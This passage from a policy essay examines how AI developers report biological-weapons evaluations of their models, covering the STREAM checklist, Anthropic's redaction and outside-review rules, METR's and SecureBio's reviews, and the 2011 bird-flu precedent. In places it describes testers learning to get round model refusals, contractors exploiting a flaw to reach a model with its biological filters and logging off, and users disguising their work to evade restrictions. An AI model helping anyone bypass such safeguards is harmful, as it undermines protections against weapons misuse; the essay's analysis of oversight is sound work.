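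OpenAI's results on that test also depended on which version it used. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent, which looks like no progress. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But an official who relied on the report would have missed the improvement.

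Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or the ability to reason and plan. Publishing one example question with its dangerous parts removed would have shown which.

The items missing from every report included example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest reasons for each gap. A company may fear that a printed question will reveal something dangerous, but it can black out the most sensitive parts. It may also fear that the question will end up in later models' training data, but publishing one example carries much less of that risk than publishing the whole test. Details of elicitation may help people get round safeguards or be commercially valuable,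 so the company can publish what is safe and show the rest to an outside body.

The failure to state what would have changed the conclusion is the hardest omission to excuse, because such a statement need not contain any biology. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to fixed scores. They ask only that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would change its conclusion, and they leave it free to revise that set. Anthropic already gave a threshold for each test, but did not explain how several results would combine into a verdict.

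The comparison has weaknesses. The authors marked the reports against their own checklist, and only one of them made the first assessment of Google DeepMind's report, although all three then discussed it. They sent their marks to the companies for comment before publishing and conceded that reasonable people could mark some items differently. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

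### Marking the July 2023 post

Anthropic's July 2023 post is harder to assess with the STREAM checklist because it was a blog post, came out two years before the standard, and described red-teaming by experts, whereas STREAM covers fixed sets of questions. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of their criteria to matter for red-teaming too, but say some would need adapting. It would therefore be unfair to grade Anthropic against the checklist, but applying it is a good way to find out how much of the missing information was dangerous.

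Six of the 28 criteria do not apply. Three concern marking by computer, and three describe a human comparison group, which Anthropic did not have. A generous marker would give the post half a point each on four of the other 22.

- It described the safeguards during testing. Anthropic wrote that the experts used an interface without the monitoring on its public service and learned to get round the model's refusals.
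- It reported results under other conditions, though without numbers. Larger models were more capable, changes in training reduced harmful answers, and filters made it harder to collect several expert-level answers in a row.
- It gave a conclusion about the size of the effect and said what the company had done in response.
- It made a forecast of two to three years and suggested that access to tools could make models more capable. The standard asks for a forecast covering the next three to six months, so this half point is the most generous of the four.

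The post therefore scores two points out of 22. Three of its four half points are for findings or forecasts, and the post gives almost none of the information a reader would need to check them. The table sorts the 18 missing items by whether Anthropic could have published them safely.

| Category | Safe to publish in full | Safe to publish in part |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The score that would count as dangerous or harmless | The kind of attacker and weapon the test was about; an example question and answer |
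| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the marking scheme and who checked it; who the graders were; how they worked; how often they agreed | |
| Model elicitation | The model version | The techniques for drawing out answers |
| Model performance | The overall success rate; the margin of error and number of runs | |
| Baseline performance | The reason for having no human comparison; some other yardstick for the scores | |
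| Results interpretation | The results that would have changed the conclusion; the time staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements among them | |

Anthropic could have published 15 of the 18 items in full and the other three with some passages removed. For instance, a developer can say that it is worried about beginners without naming the weapon, and can report how many hours testers spent getting around refusals without explaining how they did it. Just six months later, OpenAI published examples with passages removed. The danger of the material therefore explains why Anthropic left some details out of three items, but not why all 18 were missing.

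Casagrande's Senate statement supports this sorting. It gave the rough number of questions, how often his team had asked each one, and the staff's qualifications. If those facts were safe to publish in December 2023, they were almost certainly safe in July. Reading the two documents together would add about two more half points, for who wrote the questions and who marked the answers.

Some of the 15 may not have existed, but a developer can earn credit on several of the standard's criteria by explaining why it did not do something. For example, a sentence explaining why nobody had yet compared the model with a search engine would have earned credit.

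A few numbers would have let readers of the warning compare one model with another, which they could not do from the words "sometimes" and "not frequently". Suppose the rubric had 48 questions and the model answered half of them correctly. If the questions were a fair sample of everything an attacker might need to know, the 95 per cent margin of error from the choice of questions alone would be about 14 points either way. An official could then see that a later model scoring 55 per cent had not clearly improved, while one scoring 85 per cent had.

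Writing this down would have taken little work. McCaslin and colleagues' template for developers is three pages long, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Companies often write these reports on tight commercial schedules, but the 2023 post followed a six-month project and did not have to appear on the day of a product launch.

### Rules for redaction

STREAM deals with facts that a developer never wrote into its report. Redaction raises a different problem, because the developer wrote the passage and removed it before publication. Section 3.5 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has rules for redacting the company's Risk Reports, which assess catastrophic risk from its models and are published every three to six months. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic handles legal requirements separately.

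Anthropic undertakes to keep redactions to a minimum and lists four grounds for making them:

- to comply with the law or a contract, for example export controls or national security restrictions
- to protect its intellectual property, including technical details of its models and how it trains them
- to protect the public by withholding information that someone could exploit to cause harm
- to protect the privacy of individuals

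It will disclose that each redaction exists and "aim to give a brief justification", though it warns that many of the justifications will be very general.

These rules would have helped an official in 2023, who could not tell whether Anthropic was withholding a fact because it was dangerous or because it was commercially valuable. But the company writes that its reasons "include but are not limited to" the four listed, so it can redact for others. It also does not promise to say which reason applies to which passage. A short label on each redaction, such as "public safety" or "trade secret", would reveal nothing dangerous and would let readers see how much was redacted for safety.

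Anthropic's practice had been looser still in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argued that the company's new protections against weapons-related misuse were adequate. A single notice at the start covers everything removed. It lists three kinds of material that the internal version contains in more detail: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". Readers can't tell which of these reasons accounts for any particular gap. Unfinished analysis is also a weak reason for secrecy, since a company can publish a result and label it provisional.

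Later documents give a little more detail. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gave two grounds for withholding material, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and weighed them against the public benefit of publishing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, had a section on redactions. The company's first full Risk Report, published that month, listed one item in its table of contents as "[Appendix redacted]", without giving the appendix's subject or the reason for removing it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), five passages were removed from the public version of the report's section on the automation of AI research.

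Anthropic had one of its own models review its Risk Report of 14 August 2026 before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The model wrote the review in 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed it in the report.

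The review called the section it covered candid and largely faithful, but one of its criticisms concerned an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full. The model rated this incident among the most informative about model alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). It concluded that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without adding one.

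The incident apparently concerned a model's behaviour and had nothing directly to do with biological weapons, but it tested the redaction rules, and Anthropic did not do well. The company had promised to minimise redactions, yet it agreed with its own reviewer that one had gone further than necessary. The case is still weak evidence about how much could safely have been published. The reviewer was Anthropic's own product, a conflict of interest noted in the review, and nobody who has seen only the public report can judge whether the abstracted version would have been safe.

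The same report shows that Anthropic can describe a biological safety failure without giving away anything dangerous. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on outside contractors' conversations with its models. About 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used another of its models to search everything they had typed, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

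Readers learn how large the failure was, how the company searched for harm and what it found, without seeing any of the conversations. They can also see where the search might have failed, since it depended on a model spotting nearly every harmful exchange. Anthropic could publish this account more easily because it had closed the gap in April. Describing a weakness that still existed would have been riskier, which is a good reason to wait until the repair is complete.

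### What readers still have to trust

A complete report can still contain false numbers. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a reason for better reporting standards, but a company willing to do that could also fill in all 28 criteria with false figures. STREAM makes deception harder in one respect, by asking developers to state whether they registered in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body, what results would raise their assessment of the risk. A company that had done so could not quietly move the threshold after seeing the scores, though it could still choose which tests to report.

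Redaction rules also depend on trust that a company has not silently left findings out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credited Anthropic with volunteering much that was new, some of it alarming. His view of the company improved moderately, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can count and question marked redactions, but an omission leaves no mark for them to notice. Section 3.5 also covers only Risk Reports. System cards, which give the results of a new model's biological tests, can be brief without any redactions. However, Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can report concerns anonymously, so a serious omission would have to get past many people.

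An omission can also be an honest mistake. Anthropic's February 2026 report did not consider its contractors' access as a possible source of risk, although the filters were off at the time. According to The Next Web, the company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to low. The error came from a question the staff had not asked, rather than from a redaction, and neither STREAM nor section 3.5 would have forced them to ask it.

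Private questions create a further difficulty, because STREAM measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could earn full marks for describing a bad test well. It might report that two specialists had checked the answer key, but the key could still contain errors like those the anonymous biologist found within an hour of opening Anthropic's BioMysteryBench files.

Such errors can make a model look safer than it is. One of the standard's invented examples treats a score below 60 per cent as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model answers 65 per cent of the questions correctly, but a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, spread evenly across the test, it loses a tenth of its marks and scores 58.5 per cent. The developer would report, in good faith and with every criterion met, that the model had fallen below the threshold. An example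 question would reveal the problem only if it were one of the faulty ones, so someone outside the company would have to read the whole test.

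## Showing the withheld evidence to vetted outside reviewers

A vetted reviewer is an outside expert who reads a whole test, including the withheld evidence, under a duty of confidence and then tells the public what she thinks of it. A cleared reviewer also holds a government security clearance, so she can read classified material. Biologists in the United States tried something similar more than ten years before Anthropic's warning.

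### The bird-flu papers of 2011

Late in 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin were waiting to publish experiments that had made a bird-flu virus spread between mammals. Fouchier's team had sent its paper to Science, and Kawaoka's had sent its paper to Nature. The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read both papers before publication. The government appoints the board's voting members, mostly scientists and other specialists from outside government.

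The members read the complete manuscripts, including the parts they later wanted removed. In December they advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. They reasoned that a pandemic could do enormous harm, and that the scientists and health officials who needed the details could get them privately.

Nobody managed to set up that private channel. Officials who tried to design one ran into problems with export controls and freedom-of-information law. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

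The board met again at the end of March, after both teams had revised their papers. The two lead scientists explained the papers, and the members received a classified briefing. They voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone do harm, and that the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. Both papers came out within three months.

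The members read every word in 2011, but changed their minds after the authors clarified the text and answered questions. Reviewers therefore need access to the people who did the work as well as to the documents. The choice of people they hear from also matters. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that officials had picked the speakers for the March meeting in a way that favoured publication.

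### Proposals after the 2023 briefings

In its July 2023 post, Anthropic called for new third parties to run national security tests of AI models. These testers would act as intermediaries among the companies, governments and others with a stake in the results, and would have to be impartial and able to protect sensitive information. Anthropic named no candidates and set no date.

It did start a pilot disclosure process for AI developers and other groups to tell one another about risks of this kind and ways of reducing them. Such a process warns people who can act, but does not oblige them to check the warning. A rival developer that heard about Anthropic's findings would probably have tested its own models, which is useful, but would have had no particular reason to check Gryphon's marking.

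The blogger 1a3orn made a more demanding suggestion that November, which was to pay trusted opponents to review the evidence. Opponents have a motive to find mistakes, and their agreement would impress sceptics far more than a friendly expert's. Neither Anthropic nor 1a3orn said that reviewers would need a security clearance, and in 2023 one may not have been necessary, because the hazardous material belonged to a private company and its consultants.

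SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the laboratory troubleshooting test, has since proposed that the US government require independent biological testing of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submit to testing and fix the problems would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that some developers already let outsiders test their models, but that access varies, companies often decide what the outsiders may test, and nothing ensures that a developer acts on the results. SecureBio does this kind of testing, so the rule would bring it work, but its description of the gaps matches what happened in the reviews of Anthropic's reports.

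### What Anthropic promises its reviewers

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers outside review of the company's Risk Reports, is the most detailed arrangement any company has written for itself. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

Reviewers must have significant experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and should know how such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose income, reputation and success "depend entirely" on working with it and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic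 picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it.

Reviewers get a much fuller report than the public does. Anthropic will remove only what it cannot legally share or must withhold to preserve its legal rights. It says it will not remove material merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Different reviewers may read different sections, as long as at least one reviewer reads each section, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions.

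The legal exception could matter a great deal in biology. If a government agency tested a model and classified the results, Anthropic could not show them to a reviewer who lacked a security clearance. The reviewer might then read a complete account of the company's own tests without seeing the evidence that most worried the government.

Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has approved the report. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. For now, a reviewer's objection may arrive after the board and the Trust have considered the report.

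The reviewer comments on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where she disagrees and what would reduce the risk. She also judges the redactions without disclosing what they cover. The table gives an invented comment for each of the four judgements that Anthropic asks for, in a hypothetical case where the company has removed a model's scores on a biological test.

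| What the reviewer judges | What she could write |
|---|---|
| The nature and extent of the redactions | Anthropic removed two pages from the biological section, containing sample questions and all the scores. |
| The public reason for them | The company cites public safety. I agree about the questions but not about the average score. |
| The balance between the company's interests and the public's | The average score would tell readers a lot and an attacker almost nothing. |
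| Whether they affect the reviewer's disagreements | The missing scores are the main reason I think the risk is higher than the company does. |

None of these comments would help anyone build a weapon, and an official in 2023 would have learned more from them than from Anthropic's entire blog post. The last comment would be the most valuable, because she would learn from it that the withheld evidence suggests more danger than the published conclusion does.

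Reviewers may not publish confidential information, such as trade secrets, national security matters, or a model's design, cost or size. Anthropic promises not to restrict anything else they publish, including complaints about its conduct during the review.

### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic must complete a full review with at least one outside reviewer when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Redactions are significant if they remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that readers of the public version could not properly judge whether they agreed with the conclusions. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the board, the Trust or the employee responsible for the policy thinks it is.

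The condition about the model concerns AI research, not biology. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In August 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models had made its own research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

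A biological finding alone therefore cannot make outside review compulsory. Suppose Anthropic concluded that a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, and then redacted almost everything it knew about this. Its policy would require it to strengthen its safeguards, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share that material with policymakers. It would not have to show the evidence to an outside reviewer unless the model had also crossed the AI research threshold. Officials could then be in much the same position as in 2023, listening to a company describe findings that no outsider had reviewed.

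Anthropic gives no specific reason for leaving biology out. It does explain in its policy that automated AI research could make all the other dangers develop very quickly, which is a reason to treat the threshold for such research as the most serious. Fear of leaks is a poor explanation, since the company does not allow itself to withhold material from reviewers for that reason.

Extra readers would also add little to the existing risk of a leak, because Anthropic shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. If each reader had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18.1 per cent with 200 readers and 18.5 per cent with 205. The relative increase would be larger for test questions and transcripts, which fewer employees may see.

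The Trust can also ask for a review of all or part of any Risk Report, whatever the model's capabilities. Only through this power can a biological section come under compulsory review on its own. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Trust had not used it. If it did, the review could be private, and the public might learn nothing from it.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI criticised the narrow conditions in the February 2026 version of the policy. They wrote that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They accepted that established reviewing organisations might not exist yet, but pointed out that committing to work with them would encourage people to create them.

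They also described unredacted reports as going to all the company's "regular-clearance" staff. Under the July version, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff see one with minimal redactions. Anthropic may have good security reasons for the change, but fewer people inside the company can now notice when a redaction hides something important, and Anthropic has not broadened the rules on outside review to compensate.

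### METR's review of the February 2026 report

Anthropic has voluntarily invited outside review. METR, one of the organisations behind the STREAM reporting standard, reviewed the automated research section of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded in that section that there was a very low risk of its Opus 4.6 model, or a weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

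According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff a document with some of the evidence behind its claims, including an internal review of the report, results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a survey of its own staff. METR's staff also drew on their earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. For that review, they had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

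The survey was Anthropic's main evidence. Sixteen employees answered questions about Opus 4.6, including the crucial question of whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40 per cent or at 1 per cent. METR objected that nobody could conclude from this that the risk was very low.

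METR also objected to how Anthropic had followed up on employees' answers. Anthropic contacted the five of the 16 who had first given a higher answer, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic did not ask the employees who had given reassuring answers to reconsider. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

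One of the five participants never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR listed this as a significant problem because the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to correct the passage, so METR dropped the point from an updated review and published both versions.

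METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence was not enough to show it. Its staff relied instead on their own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that it had automated a dangerous field of research. If they had seen only the original report, they would probably have disagreed with its conclusion.

An official can learn from this that the company's claim was probably right but its argument was poor. The 2023 warnings made it hard to judge the two separately, because anyone who doubted Anthropic's evidence seemed to be doubting the danger. The review also caught a factual error that could be found only by reading the individual responses, which were not in the public report.

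The terms of the review were worse than those Anthropic promises in its policy. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic redact METR's text and, because the process was a pilot, veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. But readers of published reviews need to know about the veto, because if a company can suppress reviews it dislikes, the published ones will be more favorable than the full set. METR's one protection was that Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had followed.

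The work also took longer than the policy allows for. METR received the main documents on 6 March and handed over its final versions on 27 April, 52 days later. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons because, it wrote, it lacked the expertise. Its dissent is good evidence that an outside reviewer can contradict Anthropic in public, but it is not a check on the company's biological claims.

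### Who checks the biology

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new types low, with substantial uncertainty. SecureBio has the expertise to question such ratings, and has published a report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. Critics of a later Anthropic release cited SecureBio's report when describing how an outside assessor could examine all the non-public data behind a rating, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

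SecureBio has also published its principles for model assessment. Its staff undertake to ask for a version without safety filters or safety training, so that they can measure what the model would do if someone got past its safeguards. They name the versions they tested and say publicly if their access was too limited to support a judgement. They keep some test questions private and compare scores on those with scores on the shared questions, because a developer's model may have been trained on the shared ones.

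These rules also take the decision about what is too dangerous to publish away from the company, so an official reading the report would know that material was not withheld just because the developer thought it dangerous. SecureBio withholds hazardous material according to a fixed list of topics, or after consulting people in universities, civil society and government. A developer may see the report in advance and point out confidential business information, but it may not remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

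The critics had raised the matter after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known types of weapon, but judged it to be below its threshold for new types. The critics agreed with that rating on the public evidence, but found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment behind it. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess for other risks, such as its ability to act on its own.

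The critics had good reason to ask for an outside assessor in biology. The rating depended heavily on the judgement of experts who had worked with the model, perhaps fewer than ten of them, with only three assessing chemical weapons. The critics also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They needed more information to be sure, and an assessor with access could have asked for it.

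The wording of the threshold is another reason for outside review. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for new types of weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. There may be a good case for the change, since "significantly help" is vague, but a company that rewrites its own threshold as its models approach it should expect to have to persuade outsiders that the change is justified. An assessor who had seen the evidence could have published a verdict under both wordings.

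Anthropic may have consulted outside biologists without mentioning it, since critics complained only that it had disclosed no such consultation. For an official, the effect is much the same as if it had consulted no one, because she can't give weight to an opinion she has never heard of.

### Whether a reviewer could have caught the contractor failure

When METR began its review, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons were still off for its outside contractors. The company disclosed this eleven-month failure in August 2026, when it also raised the risk rating it had given in February.

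A reviewer who read the full, unredacted February report would not have found this failure, because Anthropic's staff had left out the contractors' platforms. The report did contain a clue, since it listed manual vetting of users exempt from the filters among the company's protections. In practice, tens of thousands of contractors were exempt, and The Next Web reported that outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

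A good reviewer might have asked how many accounts could use the models without the filters, and who had vetted each group. If staff had answered from memory, they would probably have left the contractors out again. If the reviewer had insisted on an answer from the computer systems, an engineer might have found the cause, a setting that turned the filters off and was meant only for internal use.

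A random check would have worked only if the reviewer had sampled from all exchanges with Anthropic's models, not just those in the filters' own records. Suppose contractors accounted for one in every thousand exchanges. If she picked 3,000 at random and asked whether the filters had checked each one, she would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one contractor exchange. A sample from the filters' records would have included none, whatever its size, because the setting that exempted contractors from the filters had also turned off the logging.

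The most reliable method would have been to test every route into the models. A reviewer could have asked for an ordinary account of each kind, including a contractor's, and used each one to send a harmless test message that the filters should block. Under Section 3.6, reviewers get a report and answers to questions, but not this kind of access. Anthropic's yearly outside check on whether it follows its policy would not have helped either, because it covers procedures and not results.

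Timing also limits what a review could have achieved, because a reviewer who started in early March, as METR did, could have ended an eleven-month failure only about a month early. The review would have helped readers of the February report more, since they might have seen the corrected rating in the spring instead of in August.

An outside tip did expose a related problem in April 2026, when Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without the biological filters. The Next Web reported that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The person who sent the tip knew something the company had missed, and didn't need a confidential report to know it. In its policy, Anthropic promises staff a way to report breaches anonymously but does not mention contractors,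 who were in a better position than most staff to notice this problem.

Anthropic concluded from the filter failure that similar problems it did not know about were more likely. Outside reviewers should probably assume the same, and spend less time on the quality of a report's arguments and more on checking whether the protections it describes are running.

### Advance readers of the misuse report

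In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including for biological research that it considered suspicious. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that the company had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days, and described five cases. The users were working scientists who had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not name them, their institutions or their countries.

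Volz reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two biosecurity specialists read the report before its release. Andrew Weber was an assistant secretary of defence under President Obama, responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, oversaw a review of national biosecurity preparedness in the same administration and briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Both are well qualified to judge whether a research project is alarming.

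Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI models. Anthropic had been more cautious, writing that it could not tell whether the research was legitimate. In one case a scientist had asked for help with a grant application for experiments meant to make a virus more harmful, and Anthropic believed the work would take place at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

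Weber may have had other reasons for his certainty, including what he learned in government, but he did not give them. It is not known whether he or Monarez saw the names that Anthropic had withheld. A reader who took his comment as a check on the report would have believed a stronger claim than the company had made.

Advance readers like these do a different job from vetted reviewers. Neither published an assessment of the evidence or the redactions, and the press quoted their reactions alongside the findings. Weber also called for only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable in biology. His view is reasonable, but he held a position on the question the report would influence.

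A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such endorsements can add. Suppose a distinguished reader would express alarm nine times in ten if the claim of substantial uplift were true and eight times in ten if it were false, because any account of scientists disguising work on viruses is alarming. The official who was 14 per cent sure of the claim after the 2023 demonstration would then be between 15 and 16 per cent sure, compared with 33 per cent after the endorsement by the government virologist who had looked hard for faults.

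The withheld names raise a different problem from Gryphon's questions. Naming a laboratory could ruin scientists who had done nothing wrong, though it would not teach anyone to make a weapon. A cleared reviewer would be especially useful here because she could compare the names with what intelligence agencies know about the institutions and report whether Anthropic's suspicions were justified, without naming anyone. Anthropic expects AI companies to keep seeing signs of threats that even governments can't see, so officials will probably hear more warnings like this.

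### Choosing and paying reviewers

The US government appointed the board that read the bird-flu papers, so neither the scientists nor the journals chose their own reviewers. Anthropic does choose its reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. That approval is a real check, but the Trust can only approve or reject the people Anthropic proposes, and a company could in good faith keep proposing people who share its outlook.

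Each section of a Risk Report needs only one reviewer, but experts who see the same evidence can disagree. On Fouchier's paper, 6 of the board's 18 voting members disagreed with the majority after reading the same text and hearing the same scientists. An official who consulted one member at random would have had a one-in-three chance of hearing the opposite of the board's verdict. If the official had consulted three, the chance that most of them disagreed with the board would still have been about one in four. A single reviewer's opinion on a biological section is far better than none, but it is weaker evidence of what experts in general would think than it may appear.

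Section 3.6 does not specify who pays. It excludes reviewers who depend "entirely" on AI companies, so an organisation that got 90% of its income from them would still be eligible. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests and does other tests without payment. It discloses whether it was paid, and never accepts payment that depends on the results. That last rule removes the most obvious financial pressure, but a company can still reward a reviewer it likes by hiring it again.

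Reviewers who take no money still need access. An organisation that wants to test the next model before release has a reason not to offend the developer, and its staff may soften a sentence without noticing. METR's review suggests that reviewers can resist this pressure, at least on a point where they agree with the company's conclusion. That case doesn't show what would happen if a reviewer concluded that a model was too dangerous to sell.

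Independent reviewers are hard to find in biology because few people know how to test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge, and most of them have worked for the developers. Gryphon worked for several companies at once, and SecureBio wrote a test that Anthropic uses. If SecureBio reviewed a rating that relied on that test, it would partly be judging its own work. Anthropic's policy sensibly allows the review to be split, so SecureBio could examine the protections while someone else examined the test results.

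Two changes would help without requiring anyone to reveal more. Developers could pay into a common fund that hired the reviewers, so that no company paid its own. Before reviewers deliver their verdict on one Risk Report, Anthropic's Trust could also guarantee them access to the next, so that they would have less to lose by being harsh.

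## Confidential reporting to governments and what the law requires

A company's outside reviewers read only what the company agrees to show them. A government can order the company to hand over its full results, or it can hire biologists and run the tests itself. Officials in 2023 would not have had to rely on Anthropic's summary if their government had done either.

With the full results, government scientists could have seen how often the models were right and regraded a sample of the answers. The company would still have chosen the questions, the testers and the model version. Scientists who run their own tests make those choices themselves, but they need a version of the model without safeguards, enough time before its release, and colleagues who understand both virology and language models.

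### The duty to report to the Commerce Department

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied mainly on requiring companies to report. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition, which CNAS (2023) reproduces, included models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use biological weapons.

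The order required companies to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-team results. Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. A success rate like the one missing from the 2023 statements would have fallen within this requirement.

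Until the department set its own threshold, the order's reporting duty applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A senior official said the main threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market", according to CIO Dive. The order therefore probably would not have required Anthropic to report the tests behind its 2023 warning, although it would have covered tests of later, larger models.

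The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Opponents objected that Congress had not meant the law for routine reporting by software companies. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The department has published no account of what companies told it about biology.

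A company that lied in its reports would also have risked prosecution under a much older law. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government in an official matter can go to prison for up to five years. That law applied to the 2023 briefings and still applies to private briefings today. A prosecutor has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, so an expert who sincerely exaggerates or makes a poor forecast commits no crime.

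### Testing by the US and UK institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the following year. The agreements gave the American institute access to major new models before and after their release, and NIST said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Neither institute can compel a company to take part.

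In May 2024 the British institute published results for five models. It had asked them more than 600 questions on chemistry and biology, and reported that several did about as well as people with doctoral training. With that many questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 4 points either way, compared with about 14 for a rubric of 48. Although the institute kept its questions secret, it told officials far more than they had learned in 2023. But because it identified the models only by colours, nobody could compare its results with what a particular company had claimed.

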